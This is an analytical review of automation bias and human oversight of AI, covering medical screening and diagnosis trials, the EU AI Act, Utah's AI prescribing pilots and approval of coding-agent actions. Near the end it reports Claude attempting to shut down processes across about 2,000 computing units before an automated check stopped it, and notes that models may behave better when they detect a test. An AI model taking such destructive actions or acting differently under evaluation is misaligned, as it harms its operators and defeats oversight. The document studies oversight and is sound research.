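Only 38% of the doctors surveyed were familiar with automation bias before the questionnaire defined it. After reading the definition, 81% considered it clinically relevant. AI is still uncommon in their specialty, so most were predicting a problem they had not yet experienced. Marchi and Corbetta argue that the specialty is more vulnerable than radiology or pathology because the AI guides the doctor during the procedure, when it can replace the doctor's own perception. If they are right, colonoscopy should also be more vulnerable than mammography.

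Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to hospitals, reports that deskilling ranked high among the concerns in a survey of 518 health care providers and administrators. Only 24% of the providers were concerned about AI's accuracy, which is a little worrying because people who don't expect a tool to make mistakes have less reason to check it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override the output or decide not to use the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation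 Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act is wrong to give this duty to the provider, or at least to the provider alone. The provider must make it possible for people overseeing the system to be aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on those people, their motivation and the organisation around them, which hospitals can influence more than providers can. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but doesn't give that organisation the same duty on automation bias.

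The duty is also hard to enforce, because an authority would have to show what an unbiased person would have decided. Knowing the true diagnosis may not be enough to show this in an individual case. In the larynx experiment, most of the cancers that pathologists missed after wrong advice were ones they also missed without AI. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the Act should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it, which seems sensible given how poorly warnings and training have worked.

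Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Medical devices count as regulated products, according to the National Law Review. Hospitals must already support their staff's AI literacy, a duty the amendment changed only slightly, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

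Developers are also waiting for technical standards. If they follow an official harmonised standard, the law presumes that they comply with the rules it covers. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out.

The rules in their present form might never apply to medical devices. The industry group MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the EU to handle high-risk requirements for medical technology through its existing device rules. The European Parliament had also proposed moving devices out of the main high-risk regime, but the final amendment kept them in, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

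A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would still remove AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, while letting the Commission add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing organisations, warned against this removal when EU health ministers met at the end of September 2026, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had objected to the Parliament's similar plan because devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations.

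### Does requiring human oversight give false comfort?

Green argues that laws like this ask people to do something they can't do. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others stress human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. All of them depend on people correcting an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do this reliably. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention.

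Green disagrees with guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful oversight, because people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. If an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

In Green's view, ineffective oversight also does harm by making a bad algorithm look acceptable. His example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. Green argues that this reassured people without fixing the score. Such oversight can also shift blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the employees who have to use it.

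He proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The FDA relies on pathologists to catch Paige Prostate's errors, which fits part of Green's description. But the medical evidence doesn't support a general claim that people can't oversee AI. Pathologists in the larynx experiment caught the cancer in about 60% of the readings where the AI was wrong, and radiologists caught at least 73% of the brain bleeds that AI services had missed. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These results suggest that the catch rate varies too much for a regulator to assume it is high.

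In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts much of Green's case but notes that researchers still debate the evidence on these biases. He recommends designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail. His six principles include collective decisions, accountability and transparency. Laux also distinguishes people who help make the original decision from those who review it afterwards. In screening, the radiologist is in the first group and an auditor of interval cancers is in the second. An auditor can't help the woman whose cancer the radiologist missed, but knows the diagnosis and can find patterns that no individual reader could see.

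Other replies try to define when oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) ties effectiveness to reducing risk, and identifies factors in the system's design, the person and the working environment that help or hinder it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of safety among several, which should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. On this view, Green's findings are a reason to improve and test oversight, and to avoid relying on it alone.

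The disagreement is therefore smaller than Green's title suggests, since he also wants evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. A regulator could require the developer of a mammography tool to measure how often readers using the tool find the cancers it misses, and to measure this again after they have used it for a year.

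## What the findings imply for overseeing more capable AI

Regulators could set such a test for a mammography tool because everyone agrees on what a missed cancer is. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is harder to test because it will attempt almost any task people can put into words. Agents are even harder to test because they use a general-purpose model to take a series of actions by themselves, such as running commands on a programmer's computer. A person may therefore have to judge what the agent is about to do as well as what it has concluded.

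### Five features of screening

Five features of breast screening make a reader's checking of AI output easier to study, and probably easier to do well. The table compares breast screening with the use of general-purpose models and agents on each feature. Everything in the last column is inference from the theory and the medical experiments.

| Screening | General-purpose models and agents | Likely effect of the difference on deference |
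|---|---|---|
| The output is a score or a mark | The output may be a long report, a program or a string of actions | More, if checking takes longer |
| Researchers have measured the tool's error rates | Error rates vary by task, and users rarely know them | Could go either way |
| Biopsies and registries eventually show who was right | Many answers never get a clear verdict | Slightly more |
| The reader could do the task unaided | The user often couldn't | More |
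| Thousands of similar cases arrive each year | Tasks differ | Possibly less, if variety holds attention |

A radiologist can check a tool's result by reading the mammogram, which takes about 30 seconds. Checking a long program line by line could take days, and few people will do that for a system that is usually right. A programmer can check some long outputs in minutes by running tests, but tests cover only the failures someone thought of, so they are better at finding wrong steps than missing ones.

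People who don't know a model's error rate could become too wary or too trusting. Late-career endoscopists gave up on computer-aided detection (CADe) because of its false alarms, while someone whose chatbot writes good letters may assume it also gives good tax advice.

Screening programmes can count interval cancers, but no one keeps a comparable record of bad business advice. This lack of data on delayed outcomes probably matters more to auditors than to users, because even in screening, individual readers learn little from outcomes.

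Unaided ability has the clearest effect on control because it is one of the four conditions of control. Someone who can't do a task without the AI, and has no easy way to check its answer, can only accept or reject that answer as given.

Long runs of normal mammograms make people search less, but researchers need many similar cases to estimate how often people catch a problem. Overseeing agents can be monotonous without providing those similar cases. An agent may ask permission for hundreds of harmless commands, while the few dangerous ones have too little in common to estimate a catch rate.

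### Physicians with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the nearest equivalent of the radiology experiments, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

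NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot and that those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. So bad advice can worsen the reasoning even of trained physicians who can choose whether to ask for it. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

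The trial also can't show how much of the gap was deference, because it compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. If physicians scored 75 alone, 85 with correct advice and 70 with wrong advice, the trial would record a gap of 15 points. Wrong advice would have lowered scores by only 5 of those points, and the other 10 would come from correct advice raising them.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians a similar task with ChatGPT-5.1 and tested a nudge meant to make them scrutinize worse advice more closely. Three of ChatGPT's six recommendations contained serious errors, so the physicians, like the Nottingham readers, may have been warier than in ordinary work.

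### Who still does the task

Endoscopists who use computer-aided detection (CADe) still perform the whole colonoscopy. That may be one reason the evidence on lost skill is mixed, with skill falling in Poland but not changing significantly in Norway. A general-purpose model can do the entire task, so its user may get no practice.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after AI help is removed, in three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that could supply the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

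| Trial (people analysed) | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 of 163 people in the control group and only six of 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers used a screening test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

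In that second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. They were probably more able or more determined, since the control group also went without AI and scored much lower.

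The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, the final problems followed immediately, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. The control group had also just practised on problems that many in the AI group had skipped. The results are good evidence that people learn less from work they hand over, but they provide little evidence about whether an experienced professional would lose an established skill.

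Shen and Tamkin's trial for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes closer to professional work. In the trial, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without, and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They hadn't finished the task significantly faster either, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, and the lowest scores came from those who had delegated the work. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, because the engineers were learning something new. It still matters for control, since engineers who don't understand a library will struggle to check code that uses it.

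Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Students who could use AI in a learning session did better on a later test without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and part of the gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group. Excluding them lowered the estimated gain, to 0.15 standard deviations in one version of the analysis, but did not remove it.

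*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews these trials and describes a pattern that could reconcile them. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mainly to people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was removed. The engineers and Liu's participants differed in a similar way. In each case the participants chose how to use the AI, so the pattern may partly reflect existing differences between them.

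If the pattern is real, an important difference from medical imaging is that each user of a general-purpose model decides how much of the task to do themselves, whereas the designers of CADe made that decision for doctors. Most of the people in Liu's second trial wanted the model to give them the answer.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve each action by default. In early 2026 Anthropic published data on how people supervised it. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

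These figures suggest that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That isn't necessarily a loss of control. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they need to interrupt less. Anthropic also notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. As with overrides in radiology, the number of interruptions can't show whether users stopped the right actions.

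Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier that reviews commands before they run blocked 89% of the same commands.

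| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. In the earlier formula, m is 95%, so adding a person to the classifier would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers didn't see the classifier's verdicts, so they weren't deferring to it. People might be even less careful if they knew the classifier had already cleared a command, although they might also look harder if far fewer requests reached them.

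The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, which would fit the theory of rare targets, but the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can run with fewer interruptions, and the testers' own work wasn't at risk. But its records of real use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

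The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those rejections are probably about taste, not danger. Still, people seem to engage with large, infrequent decisions, and designers could make use of that.

### Withdrawing oversight on purpose in Utah

Radiologists who defer to a tool remove part of a safeguard without anyone deciding to, whereas Utah is removing one deliberately, in announced steps. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an app prescribes acne treatments to adults based on facial images and a questionnaire. The app can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

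In the Utah pilot, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For up to 500 more patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), relying on the company, reports reviews at least weekly, then a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. The company also says two physicians independently check each of the first 100.

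How small an error rate could each stage detect? If a share p of prescriptions is wrong and a physician reviews n of them, the chance of seeing at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives a p of roughly 3 ÷ n. The last row of the table is based on an invented figure of 1,000 prescriptions a month from the app.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Smallest error rate very likely to show up |
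|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | 100 | 3.0% |
| Review of every case afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| 10% sample | 100 a month | 3.0% within a month, 1.0% within three |

These figures hold only if physicians recognise every error they review. If they recognised 40%, the first stage would reliably detect only error rates above 7.4%.

The company says that moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. With 100 cases, the agreement test is imprecise. An app with a true disagreement rate of 8% would still pass about 18% of the time, while one with a rate of 4%, roughly what the company reports from earlier use, would fail about 21% of the time. The test is much more reliable in the second stage, where an app with 8% disagreement would have less than a 1% chance of passing on 500 cases.

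Deference is a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose 10% of the app's prescriptions are wrong and physicians accept 60% of the wrong ones. They disagree in only 4% of cases, and the app passes comfortably with 96% agreement. Nothing suggests that Nolla's app is wrong that often, but we can't rule it out from an agreement rate when physicians see the recommendation first. Having physicians write their own prescription before seeing the app's would fix this, although some disagreements wouldn't be errors, because two good doctors may reasonably choose different creams.

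In the final stage, an error rate of 1% would mean ten wrong prescriptions a month, and the sample would include about one of them. The pilot then relies mainly on patients to report problems. That seems reasonable for acne creams, because patients can see the result and message a physician at no extra cost, but it would work poorly for a drug whose harm patients wouldn't notice.

Utah set a stricter test for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office says that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one, so it is odd that Nolla's test is easier. The easier test may be justified because acne creams are less risky, or because physicians can more reasonably disagree about which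 one to use.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also tightened a test because an overall average can hide poor results for some drugs. Doctronic, another prescription renewal service, covers nearly 200 drugs and could originally leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also says that pilots leave close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule".

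The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which had started without its advice. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair defense of the first phase, but not of the later phases, which critics object to. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

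Continuous review may protect patients less than it appears to. A physician who carefully checks one case in ten and is open about skipping the rest could learn more about the app's errors than one who clicks through every case. But the patients in the other nine cases would lose whatever protection a cursory review gave.

### Two ways to extrapolate

One argument is that if people's control over simple tools weakens, their control over more capable ones will weaken faster. A more capable system does more of the work, makes fewer errors for people to learn from, and produces output they may be unable to judge. Liu and colleagues connect their results to "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people could lose their influence through many small steps that each seem harmless.

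The coding experiment gives this argument some support. Testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands, whereas the specialists in the larynx and brain-bleed studies caught about 60% or more of what the AI missed. But the AI's capability may not explain the difference, because the medical specialists were looking for disease, while the testers were trying to write code and treated the requests as interruptions. A system's capability can also help the people overseeing it, as when one model checks another's commands. And it is a very large extrapolation from a 15-minute experiment with fractions to a society that has lost its influence.

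The opposing argument starts from the outcomes in MASAI, where radiologists found more cancers while reading far less. If people and AI do well together, the argument goes, organisations should stop asking people to check every case and instead put the effort into audits and into designing systems that can do little harm when they fail.

This is persuasive for screening, where each missed cancer harms one woman and a registry eventually records it. It is less persuasive for an agent, because the harm from one action can outweigh the benefit of thousands of good ones. Anthropic reports that Claude once tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 of the company's computing units, which would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of chips, but the automated check stopped it. If the check stops 89% of such commands, an organisation whose agents attempted one a week would still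 have five or six get through each year.

Audits also need very large samples to show that serious harm is rare. To be 95% confident that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, an auditor would have to examine about 30,000 tasks without finding any, and be able to recognise it if it occurred. Planted test cases could shorten the work, but a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test, which makes the results less informative.

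The case for auditing frequent, reversible decisions with countable outcomes is strong, and the medical trials support it. For rare, irreversible actions, average performance is the wrong measure, and having a person approve hundreds of requests is also a weak safeguard. It seems more promising to restrict what the agent can do and have a person decide on the few exceptions.

People might also judge requests better if they received fewer of them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the rest. About one in 12 flagged commands would be dangerous, so a person who reviews only those has a reason to pay attention, but never sees the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier misses.

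### What is left of the case for tools

Aguirre's case for building tools instead of superintelligence relied partly on people staying closely involved in what a system does, and the evidence from imaging weakens that part of the case.

Defenders of tools can reply that Aguirre also relied on tools being narrow and having little autonomy, and that these protections remain when human vigilance fails. A faulty mammography tool does serious harm to the women whose cancers it misses, but it can't run commands, move money or resist being switched off. Its narrow task limits the damage even if the radiologist has stopped checking. A hospital that discovers the fault can turn the tool off and go back to double reading.

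This is a good reply, but it depends on people being able to go back to working without the AI. In the MASAI trial, double reading took nearly 80% more readings than AI-supported screening. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload couldn't simply resume double reading, even if every remaining radiologist had kept their skills. The damage also becomes less limited as more hospitals rely on the same product.

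A tool can also stop being a tool without any change to its software. Nolla's app stays equally narrow from its first stage to its last, but it starts by making suggestions to physicians and ends up prescribing to patients. Utah first authorised AI to renew prescriptions, and within about a year it had authorised AI to start them. A policy of building only tools would therefore need rules about who may remove the human check and what evidence they must produce. Utah has such rules, and Nolla needs the state's written approval for each step, but a programmer can let a coding agent run unattended just by changing a setting.
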